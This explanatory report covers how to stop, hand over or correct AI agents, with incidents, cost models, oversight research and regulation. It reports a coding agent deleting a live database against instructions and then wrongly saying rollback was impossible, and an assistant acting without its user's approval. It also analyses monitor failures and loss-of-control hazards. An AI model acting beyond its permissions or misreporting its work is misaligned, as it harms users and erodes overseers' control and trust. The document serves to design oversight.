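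Rollback also worked in a well-known incident in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. The software investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring it, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The separation matters more than the rollback because it stops an agent from reaching the live database and deleting it.

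### Compensating for what nobody can undo

Once an action has reached someone else's system, the operator usually has to offset it. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to do this in *Sagas* (1987). They divided a long transaction into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, … *T*ₙ and gave each a compensating step *C*₁, *C*₂, … *C*ₙ. If the fourth step fails, the system runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁ in that order.

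For a travel booking, the steps might be to reserve a flight, reserve a hotel and charge the customer. If the charge fails, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. These compensating steps can fail too, so the system must be able to repeat them safely. Refunds need more care than cancellations because a repeated refund pays the customer twice. Designers can also put the step that is hardest to offset last, after everything else has succeeded.

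Compensation rarely undoes an action completely. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and the customer may already have told colleagues about the trip. The Australian assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list without its user's approval could presumably have cancelled its own user's class, but it couldn't reverse the removal. If the class had filled up in the meantime, even the gym would have had to take a place from somebody else to restore the customer's. ASD advises individuals to use such agents only for low-risk tasks and recommends that people approve agents' actions, particularly where other users or outside services may be involved.

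An operator should therefore work out the compensating action before allowing an agent to act. If nobody can name one, the agent's action needs approval or a delay.

### How a remedy took working servers out of service

An automatic remedy can turn a false alarm into a real failure. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services had a long outage in Northern Virginia, its most popular region. InfoQ (2025) traces the start to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* divides the effects into three periods, and the one that began at 5:30 a.m. on 20 October involved an automatic safeguard.

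AWS's network load balancers distribute requests among servers. A health-check system regularly tests whether the balancers and the servers behind them respond, and removes any that fail from the list of addresses that customers' software uses. This is normally sensible because it sends traffic away from broken machines.

That morning, the health-check system was bringing new machines into use before their network settings had reached them, so checks failed even though the equipment they tested was working. The system removed this equipment, restored it when the next check succeeded, then removed it again. *How a DNS Glitch Triggered a Global AWS Outage, an In-Depth Analysis* (Chakraborty, 2025) describes how addresses kept moving in and out of the list as a result.

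The constant changes overloaded the health-check system and delayed its tests. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took capacity in entire data-centre zones out of service and left some applications with too little to handle their traffic. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover. Working equipment came back into service, and the connection errors stopped.

Removing the servers would have been right if they had been broken, but the monitor was faulty and nothing limited how much capacity the automation could remove. Suppose an application runs in three zones, each able to carry half its peak traffic. It can lose one zone and still serve that peak, but losing two leaves half of the peak traffic unserved. A rule that automation may remove only one zone at a time would prevent this, even if the monitor is wrong about all three. AWS announced such a limit after the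 outage. When many independent machines seem to fail together, operators also have good reason to suspect the monitor.

Guardrails for AI agents can do similar damage on a smaller scale. *What Can Be Enforced?* tested two gates on office tasks with no attack present. A gate that rarely intervened left task completion at 26.4%, while one that intervened in 85% of cases lowered it to 16.3%, a relative loss of almost 40%.

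A remedy that works can hide a growing problem. If a program restarts the refund agent whenever the agent gets stuck, customers may notice nothing while the number of restarts rises from one a week to fifty a day. Operators should count how often each remedy runs and call a person when the count passes a limit.

### When to declare recovery

When an alarm stops, that is weak evidence of recovery, because the monitor may have missed the fault or the remedy may be hiding it. The operator should check the outcome separately. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot washing a cup. Completing all the washing movements doesn't show that the cup is clean, so cleanliness must be tested separately.

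For the refund desk, reasonable criteria would be:

| Before declaring recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrong payments have stopped | The bank's records, not the agent's report |
| Staff understand the cause | They can reproduce the fault and show that the correction prevents it |
| Records agree | Every payment matches one order, and no payment is pending without an owner |
| Affected customers have an answer | Staff have paid, refused or corrected each disputed claim |
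| The agent works without the temporary remedy | A trial period at normal speed with normal permissions |
| The remedy is ready for next time | A new checkpoint and a tested backup |

The length of the trial period depends on how often the fault appeared. If it affected 1 refund in 200, 50 correct refunds are weak evidence of a fix, because an agent that still had the fault would produce such a run about 78% of the time. It takes about 600 correct refunds in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The shop can restore permissions gradually during the trial, starting with small refunds it could afford to lose.

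AWS's outage shows that recovery can take much longer than repair. Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses at 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages the company's physical servers then had such a large backlog that tasks timed out before finishing, and retries added to the queue. Engineers had to slow incoming work and restart some of the machines before the system could catch up. New virtual servers did not start normally again until 1:50 p.m. Engineers kept the automatic failover off until 2:09 p.m., after the systems that had given it misleading information were working again.

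## Comparing the responses and combining them in one system

AWS's automatic failover took working servers out of service because of a false alarm, while Knight Capital's staff let a real fault continue because nobody ordered a stop. When an alarm sounds, operators usually don't know whether the fault is real. Designers can still compare the responses in advance by working out how much harm each would cause on average, given how likely a fault is.

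### The expected loss of each response

Let *p* be the probability that the process is faulty, given everything known when the alarm sounds, and let *H* be the harm if a faulty process keeps running. The average loss from each response is then as follows.

| Response | Expected loss | What the other symbols mean |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | *pH* | |
| Hard shutdown | *S* + *prH* | *S* is the cost of stopping, and *r* the share of the harm that the stop fails to prevent |
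| Handoff | *C* + *pmH* | *C* is the cost of staff time, and *m* the share of the harm that gets through because of delay or human error |
| Remediation | *F* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H* | *F* is the cost of the remedy, and *q* the share of the harm it prevents |

The operator incurs *S*, *C* or *F* whether or not the fault is real. *S* includes the lost service, the restart and any damage the stop causes.

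Stopping beats continuing when *S* + *prH* is less than *pH*, which means when

***p* > *S* ÷ [(1 − *r*)*H*].**

If the stop prevents all the harm, the threshold is *S*/*H*. A stop that costs $4,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 8%. If the stop comes late and prevents only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to 16%.

The same reasoning applies to single decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a rule for an agent that either acts on its own prediction or passes the decision to a person. The agent should act only if its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If a clerk's review costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $100, the agent needs to be at least 95% sure. The paper also proves that systematic overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the expected cost, since an overconfident agent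 acts too often and an underconfident one asks too often. The rule leaves out the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, so it makes asking look somewhat better than it is.

### The refund agent in figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A monitor reports that the refund agent may be paying forbidden claims, and there is a 20% chance that the report is right. If the agent is faulty and keeps running, the shop loses $50,000. Stopping the agent costs $4,000 and prevents any further harm. A handoff costs $200 in staff time, but 28% of the harm still occurs. Limiting the agent to small refunds costs $500 and prevents 90% of the harm.

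In a variant of the example, an attacker controls the agent. The probability of a fault is now 95%, and the possible harm is $500,000. The remedy prevents only half of that harm, because the attacker can switch to many small refunds. The other figures stay the same.

| Response | Suspected fault | Attacker in control |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $10,000 | $475,000 |
| Hard shutdown | $4,000 | $4,000 |
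| Handoff | $3,000 | $133,200 |
| Remediation | $1,500 | $238,000 |

For a suspected fault, remediation has the lowest total cost because it is inexpensive and prevents most of the harm. For an attacker, shutdown has by far the lowest total cost, and remediation would have to prevent more than 99.2% of the harm to match it.

With the figures for a suspected fault, each response is the cheapest over some range of probabilities.

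| Probability that the agent is faulty | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6% | Continue |
| 0.6% to 3.3% | Handoff |
| 3.3% to 70% | Remediation |
| Above 70% | Hard shutdown |

When a fault is rare, the probability *p* that a single alarm is real is often low. For the monitor that wrongly flags 2% of good runs, only 1 alarm in 22 is real, so *p* is about 4.5%. At that probability, remediation costs $727 on average and a handoff $835, so the choice between them hardly matters, but an automatic shutdown would waste more than $3,000 per alarm.

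The shop can also investigate the alarm before choosing a response. Suppose the $50,000 of harm would build up evenly over ten hours, and a clerk can determine with certainty within ten minutes whether the agent is faulty. The expected harm during those ten minutes is $167. The shop then has to stop the agent in only one case out of five, which adds $800 on average. The total of $967 is less than the $1,500 for remediation, before counting the clerk's pay. The advantage disappears if the check takes longer than 42 minutes, and few real checks give a certain answer.

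### When stopping costs more than the fault

In a moving vehicle, *S* can be greater than *pH*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a driverless car on a motorway detects a possible camera fault that has a 10% chance of being real. Loss here is the chance of a serious crash. If the fault is real, driving on to the next exit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, so continuing has an expected loss of 1 in 10,000. Stopping in the lane for half an hour, at a risk of 1 in 1,000 per hour, has an expected loss of 1 in 2,000, which is five times as high.

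Stopping would be better only if the probability of a fault exceeded 50%. If driving on with a faulty camera carried a risk of only 1 in 3,000, the threshold *S*/*H* would be 150%, so stopping in the lane would not be justified even if the fault were certain. Slowing down and driving to the shoulder may be better than either stopping in the lane or driving on. If the manoeuvre itself carries a risk of 1 in 50,000 and prevents 80% of the harm, its expected loss is 1 in 25,000.

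### Which inputs are hardest to estimate

The loss caused by stopping is the easiest input to measure, because an operator can use shutdown drills and past outages. The probability of a fault is much harder to estimate, particularly if the fault has rarely or never occurred. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered building a numerical model of how an AI company could lose control of its own coding agents, but decided against it. They found no accepted way to break such an event into steps and no past catastrophe of this kind from which to estimate frequencies. They also found tests of an AI model's tendency to misbehave too immature to fill the gap.

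The harm *H* is hard to estimate for a similar reason, since a few extreme cases may account for most of it. An average of past incidents will be far too low if the worst case hasn't happened yet.

In the refund example, though, the shop doesn't need a precise probability, because remediation is the cheapest response whenever *p* is between 3.3% and 70%. The choice is much more sensitive to *q*, the share of harm the remedy prevents. If *q* is 70% instead of 90%, remediation costs $3,500 and a handoff becomes cheaper. Operators usually estimate *q* from tests with known faults, so their estimates are likely to be too high for a new fault and much too high for an attacker who adapts. Testing the remedy on unfamiliar faults would therefore help the shop more than refining its estimate of *p*.

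### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

When nobody can quantify the losses, a qualitative comparison is still useful. Partnership on AI uses three factors to decide how robust an agent's failure detection has to be: stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily someone could correct it), and affordances (what the agent's architecture allows it to do).

| Factor | Examples that call for stronger controls | Examples that call for weaker ones | Closest input in the comparison |
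|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to financial data, work in a regulated high-risk field, changes to critical code | Summarising text, scheduling meetings | *H* |
| Reversibility | Payments, deleted records, sent messages | Work in a test environment | *q*, and the part of *H* that remains after repair |
| Affordances | Free choice of tools, memory that lasts between sessions | Fixed tools and workflows | *p*, and the detection delay |

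The refund agent makes payments that are hard to recover, but it has few tools, so it needs strong checks at the point of payment and fewer elsewhere. If the shop gives it a lasting memory, its behavior can then drift gradually, and checking each payment on its own is no longer enough.

The factors have to be judged together and for each action. Scheduling is low-stakes in Partnership on AI's examples, but the Australian assistant that booked gym classes took an action it could not reverse. Its user would have needed an approval step for that action, even if the rest of the calendar work could run unsupervised.

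None of the three factors covers the harm that stopping an agent can cause. This is reasonable for a framework about detection, because a stronger monitor is useful whatever response follows. But a designer can't use the framework to decide whether to stop an agent. An agent that controls a drug pump and one that transfers money both score high on stakes and low on reversibility, but it may be safe to halt only the one that transfers money.

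Time is also missing, though Sharma and Pursiainen include it in their criteria for critical infrastructure. They reserve operation without routine human involvement for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds. In a large infrastructure failure or cyberattack, by contrast, people should set the AI's goals and limits. The same power grid may need both arrangements at once and may have to switch between them as conditions change.

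### When one error makes the next more likely

The comparison so far treats *p* as fixed, but one mistake by an agent can lead to others. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then rely on the misleading result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models when to transfer control if incidents cluster in this way.

They distinguish two types of incident. In a state incident, the agent has or reports a false picture of its surroundings, for example by claiming that a setup step is missing when it is there. In an action incident, it attempts something invalid, such as reading a file at a path that doesn't exist. The rate of each type *i* at time *t* is

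**λᵢ(*t*) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(*t* − *s*).**

Here μᵢ is the rate if there were no earlier incidents. The sum runs over all earlier incidents, where *j* is the type of an earlier incident and *s* is when it happened. The function φ gives how much that incident still raises the rate, and it shrinks over time. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, or a self-exciting process, and also use it to model earthquakes and their aftershocks.

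In Yan and colleagues' simulator, state incidents normally occur at a rate of 0.35 per unit of time. If nobody checks the agent's work, one state incident raises this rate by 0.40, to 0.75. After 1.5 units of time, the increase has shrunk to 0.05. Over a long enough period, each incident directly causes an average of 0.5 further incidents. Counting the incidents that those cause in turn, the average total is one. If the clustering is one and a half times as strong, each incident leads to an average of three more.

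### Evidence from agent logs

Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help to predict later ones. Using two sets of recorded agent runs, they compared models with a memory of past incidents against otherwise identical models without one. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened in runs not used to fit it. A positive gain means that the model with memory scored higher.

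| Data and prediction | Gain from incident history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing of errors | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, timing and type of errors | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, failure at each decision | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

AgentLogs contains traces of coding agents on GitHub, and the test used 78 sessions with 52 incidents. The gain in timing averages about 0.2 nats per incident, a modest improvement. ODCV-Bench records agents working on tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. It provided 9,017 decisions, 270 of which involved a failure such as a call missing a required argument.

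The intervals exclude zero, but they don't account for several sources of uncertainty. Only eight of the 78 test sessions contained more than one error, and the labels are provisional. In an earlier split of the same data, with 26 test sessions, the 95% intervals for both AgentLogs measures included zero. Yan and colleagues also explored the data before choosing the larger test set, and they call the analysis exploratory.

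A difficult task can produce several errors independently, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, so clustering doesn't prove that one error caused the next either. The cause affects the choice of response. If the agent's own mistakes are misleading it, a person who corrects them can prevent more, but correcting one mistake does little when the task is simply too hard, and the person may have to take over the whole task.

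### When the model transfers control

The second half of the work is a simulation with two modes. In one, a person directs the project with help from the AI and decides how carefully to check its work. In the other, the AI works alone with minimal safeguards. Checking takes effort and weakens the effect of past incidents on later ones, but doesn't change the basic rate of incidents.

Each transfer of control carries a fixed penalty. The supervisor also chooses how urgently to seek a transfer, and greater urgency carries a larger penalty. A learning program received the recent history of incidents and was trained to maximise a score that combines project quality with penalties for operation, supervision, risk and switching. Higher scores are better, and all scores are negative because the penalties outweigh the benefits.

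| Policy | Score when the AI starts in control | Score when the person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy with incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without detailed history | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Person always in control | | −96.0 |

When the AI started in control, the policy with incident history closed about 93% of the gap between leaving it in control and the benchmark. When the person started in control, it closed about 75% of the corresponding gap. Without the detailed history, switching did worse than leaving the person in charge throughout. However, the history did not improve two of the alternative learning methods that Yan and colleagues tried.

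The results also show how the best division of work depends on risk and cost.

| Change to the simulation | Time under human control, AI starts | Time under human control, person starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 58% |
| Clustering half as strong | 1% | 5% |
| Clustering 1.5 times as strong | 74% | 98% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76% | 99.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 14% | 19% |
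| Switching fee doubled | 43% | 82% |

Weak clustering almost eliminated human control, even though each run still averaged between five and six incidents. In this model, human checking prevents only the incidents that earlier ones would have caused, so it helps little when incidents don't spread. Doubling the switching fee made whichever side started in control more likely to keep it. The choice of who starts a task in control therefore matters more where handoffs are difficult.

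Yan and colleagues built the clustering and the benefits of checking into the simulator, so the results aren't evidence that either exists to the same degree in real work. They also assume that the supervisor learns of each incident when it happens. If detection were delayed, incidents could accumulate before anyone took over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. A switch in the model is also never immediate. Even at the highest permitted urgency, about one takeover in seven takes more than twice the average wait. Yan and colleagues say the mechanism is "not a guaranteed instantaneous emergency stop" and that critical incidents may need a separate override.

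If the model is right, the refund desk should count recent errors when choosing a response. One wrong refund may leave the probability of a serious fault in the range where remediation is the best response, while three within an hour may raise it above 70%, where shutdown becomes better. After such a cluster, the clerk should also keep control for a while, even if the next few refunds are correct.

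### Why a combination can beat every single response

The attacker example has a weakness, because it assumes the shop knows it is under attack. If the shop mistakes the attack for an ordinary fault, it will choose remediation, with an expected loss of $238,000.

A hard limit reduces the cost of that mistake. Suppose the payment system automatically cuts the agent off once it has lost $6,000, and that a remedy either works completely or not at all. The shop pays $500 for the remedy and, if it fails, loses a further $6,000 to the fault and $4,000 to the shutdown. The expected loss is $700 for the suspected fault and $5,250 for the attack. For the suspected fault, the combination costs less than half as much as remediation alone. For the attack, it costs close to what an immediate shutdown would, even though nobody has recognised the attack.

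This is the main reason to place a simple limit beneath more selective responses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar range of interventions, from slowing and pausing an agent to isolating and finally terminating it. It also recommends that developers put the stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning process and that operators set thresholds to match the severity of the anomaly.

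### A layered design for the refund desk

The design below has four layers. The times and limits are examples, and a real shop would set them from its own records. Every refund that passes the first check waits in the shop's ten-minute queue, where staff or software can still cancel it.

| Layer | What it does | Time budget | Who or what may trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checks | A gate compares each refund with the order records, and a monitor looks for suspicious patterns across refunds | 2 seconds for the gate, 2 minutes for the monitor | Automatic for every refund |
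| Narrow remedy | The payment system holds flagged refunds and limits the agent to four refunds an hour of at most $50 each | 1 minute after the alarm | The monitor or any clerk |
| Handoff | A clerk decides on the held refunds and on whether the agent may continue | 1 hour | The monitor, the agent or any clerk |
| Hard limit | The payment system cancels the agent's key and freezes the queue | 1 minute | Automatic at $6,000 of refunds in an hour, or anyone on duty |

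The early checks and the remedy together take about three minutes, so a bad refund that gets past the gate is still in the queue when the remedy takes effect. If cancelling the refund takes up to a minute, there are six minutes to spare.

The loss the shop can accept while a person decides determines how long the handoff can take. At 40 refunds an hour and up to $500 each, a faulty agent could pay out $20,000 an hour. If the shop can accept a further loss of $200, a clerk would have 36 seconds. Once the remedy has limited the agent to $200 an hour, the clerk has an hour. The remedy gives the clerk this time even if it misidentifies the fault, as long as the payment system enforces the limit.

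The agent can also ask for help before anything has gone wrong. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information itself or wait for help from a person with limited time. If submitting a question has little downside, the best policy is to ask at once and keep searching until the answer arrives or further searching is no longer worthwhile. A refund agent that can't find an order could open a ticket immediately and keep looking, which reduces the waiting time in the handoff.

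The hard limit has to be well above normal business to avoid tripping needlessly. If refunds in the busiest hour of last year came to $4,000, an hourly limit of $6,000 leaves some room for growth. The payment system should count each refund when it enters the queue, so that it can still freeze the last ten minutes of payments when the limit trips. An attacker who discovers the hourly limit could stay just below it, so the shop also needs a daily limit.

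Two layers may disagree about the same refund. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a system for running AI agents, handles this by giving each type of action a minimum level of oversight, ranging from full autonomy to an unconditional block. A safety check can raise that level but never lower it. If the shop requires approval for every refund above $200, a $300 refund still needs approval even when the monitor finds no problem.

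### When a person or the monitor does not respond

Each layer needs a default for the case in which the next person or program fails to act.

- **The gate fails.** No refund enters the queue without its approval, so refunds wait.
- **The monitor fails.** It sends a signal every ten seconds. If the payment system receives none for a minute, it applies the narrow limits, and after 30 minutes it cancels the agent's key. If there are signs of tampering, it cancels the key at once.
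- **The clerk doesn't answer.** After 20 minutes the request goes to a second clerk. After an hour the agent loses its key, flagged refunds stay on hold, and customers receive a message about the delay.
- **The payment system can't count refunds.** It refuses new ones.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) uses similar defaults for an agent that diagnoses faults in safety-critical equipment. If data are missing or conflicting, a supervising program blocks all physical action, gives a short explanation and alerts a person. In less severe cases it lets the equipment run at reduced output or limits the agent to monitoring.

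The defaults above end in a stop because the refund desk is safe when it isn't paying. In other systems, the lowest layer has to preserve the essential function. A drug pump would fall back on its preset dose, and a self-driving car on a manoeuvre it has already planned. A one-hour handoff also wouldn't work for the car, since a driver may have only a few seconds to take over.

### Latency and rollback constraints

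Carlucci and colleagues provide a way to check whether such a design still works once it is in use. Using methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries, they analysed a generic AI company whose coding agents can change its software. For each hazard, they set out what must prevent it, how the system should return to safety if prevention fails, and how it should recover from any losses. Two of the hazards concern slow oversight and blocked shutdowns.

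| Stage | If oversight is slower than the agent | If something blocks a rollback or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Detect and intervene before the agent can complete a safety-relevant action | Allow no technical or operational dependency that prevents a safe rollback or emergency stop |
| Correct | Slow the agent or hold its outputs until oversight catches up | Restore the ability to roll back and stop before the agent continues |
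| Recover | Halt the agent, audit and repair what it did, and change the design before it restarts | Stop it by other means, such as cutting its network access, and remove the dependency before using it again |

The latency constraint is hard to meet. According to Carlucci and colleagues' summary of public documents, human review of flagged activity by internal coding agents can happen about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. If the agent works for an hour, a person may see its first action 90 minutes after it happened. Slowing the agent wouldn't be enough, and the company would have to hold risky changes until someone had reviewed them.

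At the refund desk, the clerk's queue is the most likely cause of excessive delay. The payment system should slow the agent automatically if the oldest request has waited more than an hour, because otherwise nothing would enforce the hourly budget.

Rollback can stop working without anyone noticing. A checkpoint may have become unreadable, or the shutdown program may run on the same server as the agent. The shop may have moved so many clerks to other work that nobody could take over the refunds. The constraint requires the shop to test for these problems regularly and to suspend new refunds until it has fixed any it finds. Cancelling the agent's key at the payment company should work even if the normal stop fails.

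### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

*The Law of Stop* (2026) lists what a rule about interruption must settle: who has the authority, what triggers it, in what order the steps follow, how someone can contest the stop, and who is liable if the stop was wrong. In the refund design, anyone on duty may stop the agent, because a needless stop costs $4,000 and a missed one may cost far more. The agent may ask for a stop but can't lift one.

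Carlucci and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry in AI companies' published safety documents, which name someone with authority to approve a temporary deployment before a full audit, but no one with authority to pause or restrict a deployment. The analysis covers only public material, so the companies may have assigned that authority internally.

A restart should be harder than a stop. For the refund desk, reasonable rules would be:

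1. Staff have found the cause, or have replaced the agent with a version they have verified.
2. The operator has tested the stop and the rollback since the last change.
3. Two named people approve the restart, and at least one of them isn't responsible for the desk's refund targets.
4. The agent starts under the narrow limits and regains larger refunds in steps.
5. A second shutdown for the same reason within a month keeps the agent off until someone outside the team has reviewed the design.

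Like the stricter return condition in the Simplex architecture, the fourth rule also prevents rapid switching, here between the agent and the clerks.

Someone also has to repair what the agent did before the stop. The Singapore Consensus gives this job to whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts. For a refund agent, the payment company may control part of that environment, so the shop needs an agreement with the company in advance.

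### The objection that layers create new failures

Every layer is another piece of equipment that can break, raise false alarms or interfere with the rest. Critics of layered designs can point to AWS's failover. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways in which an intervention can do damage of its own:

- A stop interrupts an operation between its destructive and its constructive half.
- A terminated process leaves a shared resource locked, so other processes can't use it.
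- A correction introduces new defects because it overlooks side effects of the original mistake.
- A needless stop makes people less willing to order or obey the next one.

These scenarios are hypothetical. A language model helped generate about 250 of them from the control structure. After independent verification, a separate instance of the model grouped them into about 30 types. Carlucci and colleagues did not estimate how often any of them occurs.

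Needless interventions also add up across layers, as false alarms do when a monitor checks the same run repeatedly. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, stricter rules during operation reduce the risk of catastrophe but may block harmless unusual cases, and human approval makes the system slower and more expensive.

Layers can also interfere with one another. If the remedy replaces cash refunds with store credit, the monitor may flag the sudden rise in store credit as a new anomaly. The shop can test the six possible pairs among four layers for such interference, but eight layers have 28 pairs, which would be a burden to test after every change.

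The most serious version of the objection is that the layers may fail together. In the attacker example, the hard limit's value depends heavily on whether it still works when the remedy has failed.

| How often the hard limit fails when the remedy has failed | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never | $5,250 |
| 1 time in 100 | About $7,600 |
| 1 time in 2 | About $121,600 |

A limit that fails once in 100 times is almost as good as a perfect one, but a limit that fails half the time loses most of its value. This might happen if the limit relies on the same false records as the remedy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns of this problem with AI monitors, which have the same kinds of weakness as the agents they supervise. Another model supervising the monitor would have them too. Fixed rules avoid this problem but cover fewer unexpected failures.

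Layers that start out independent can also weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the same policies often determine an agent's permissions, the monitor's thresholds and the amount of human review. Under pressure to work faster, staff may grant a few exceptions, silence an alarm that has never found anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the workload grows. Each change may be reasonable, but they all reduce the margin for error. Changing the model can cause a similar problem overnight, because the monitor was adjusted to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from public documents and have not confirmed them in a working company. They suggest tracking the time from alarm to intervention, the workload per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions.

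The objection is convincing against adding many similar monitors, because each brings more false alarms and interactions but catches few additional faults. It is much weaker against a simple hard limit that uses separate records and is maintained by a different team. In the example of a suspected fault, adding the limit to the remedy saves $800 per alarm, while a needless shutdown costs $4,000. Leaving aside upkeep, the limit therefore pays for itself if it causes fewer than one needless shutdown per five alarms.

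It is still unclear whether layered systems achieve such savings in practice. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that some studies measure whether agents stop at the right time and others measure the harm they do outside their task, but none measures both. A team that adds a layer should therefore record the losses it prevents and the interruptions it causes, and remove it if the interruptions outweigh the prevented losses.

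## What laws and official guidance require

By autumn 2026, most official rules on how to stop, hand over or correct an AI process were voluntary, postponed or still before a legislature. National cybersecurity agencies have published two joint sets of guidance. CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia led the first, published in December 2025, on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that controls physical processes such as water treatment. The second, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* from ASD's ACSC, followed in May 2026. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has extended its AI standard for government bodies to cover agents. The main US proposal on shutdowns is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

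| Rule | Response it asks for | Whom it addresses | Status | Allowance for the danger of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | A stop that a person can trigger, with backup as an option | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, but these duties start in 2027 and 2028 | The halt must end in a safe state |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Handoff, then an automatic stop | Makers of cars with automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | The car warns the driver and brakes gently, but may stop in its lane |
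| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Replacement or shutdown | Any organisation that uses AI | Voluntary, since 2023 | The system should be able to fail safely |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC | Anomaly checking, then conventional or manual control | Infrastructure operators | Voluntary | Essential operations should continue |
| ASD's ACSC | Monitoring, pauses and handoff | Organisations that build or run agents | Voluntary | Agents should keep some functions if others fail |
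| Digital Transformation Agency | All three | Australian government agencies | Best-practice guidance | A shutdown should restore the last safe state |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown, possibly with milder steps first | The largest AI companies | Bill | Officials must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the rules |

### The EU AI Act, the UN driving rule and the NIST framework

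Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help keep a power grid safe. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene or use a stop button, or a similar procedure, that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A button that cuts the power is therefore acceptable only if the system is safe without power. An AI system that adjusts the dose from a drug pump, for example, could halt while the pump continues at a preset dose.

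Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, or by other means. The Act's requirement for a way to stop the system is therefore stricter than its provision on backups, although stopping safely often depends on having a backup.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. According to the National Law Review, an amendment has moved the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would require the shop to give it a stop button.

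The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping in the countries that apply it, and combines a handoff with a stop. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a standstill, normally at least ten seconds after the request. It can start slowing immediately if there is a severe fault. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers, but about one in 100 older drivers who had been reading would need longer. The regulation limits how hard the car should normally brake, but the car can comply by stopping in a motorway lane.

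The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It calls for organisations to have mechanisms and assigned staff to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Superseding means something else takes over, so an organisation can follow the framework without losing the service. The framework lets each organisation decide which of these responses to use and when.

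### Switching off the AI but not the plant

Agencies from seven countries wrote the December 2025 guidance. They want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", which in practice means switching off the AI while the plant keeps running. Their recommendations are spread over several chapters. At a water works where an AI system adjusts the chlorine dose, they would fit together as follows:

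1. Before the AI goes live, engineers record a known good state and set limits for safe behaviour.
2. A monitor looks for drift, unusual outputs and signs of an attack.
3. If the AI's results fall below a performance or safety threshold, the plant returns to its conventional controller, which doses chlorine by a fixed rule, or to manual control.
4. Staff follow a prepared procedure for bypassing or replacing the AI, which is part of the plant's ordinary safety and incident plans.

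This resembles the Simplex architecture, with the conventional controller as the backup. An AI that saves chemicals by running the process close to its limits could leave that controller too little time to react. A plant designed around AI may have no conventional controller and would need to build one.

Manual control requires people who can still do the job. The agencies warn, much as Bainbridge did in 1983, that relying on automation erodes people's skills. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

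The agencies want operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. But they warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices. When an AI system changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensors to trigger human intervention.

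False alarms can also cause accidents, because they lead to needless downtime and distract operators. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. The same calculation showed that only 1 in 22 of the refund monitor's alarms was real.

The agencies' worked example is a fictional AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It can read the plant's data but can't change anything. A wrong prediction may lead the owner to replace a part too early, and the generator keeps running if someone switches the AI off. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it lasting access. An operator who follows this advice has much less need for a sophisticated fallback, because little depends on the AI.

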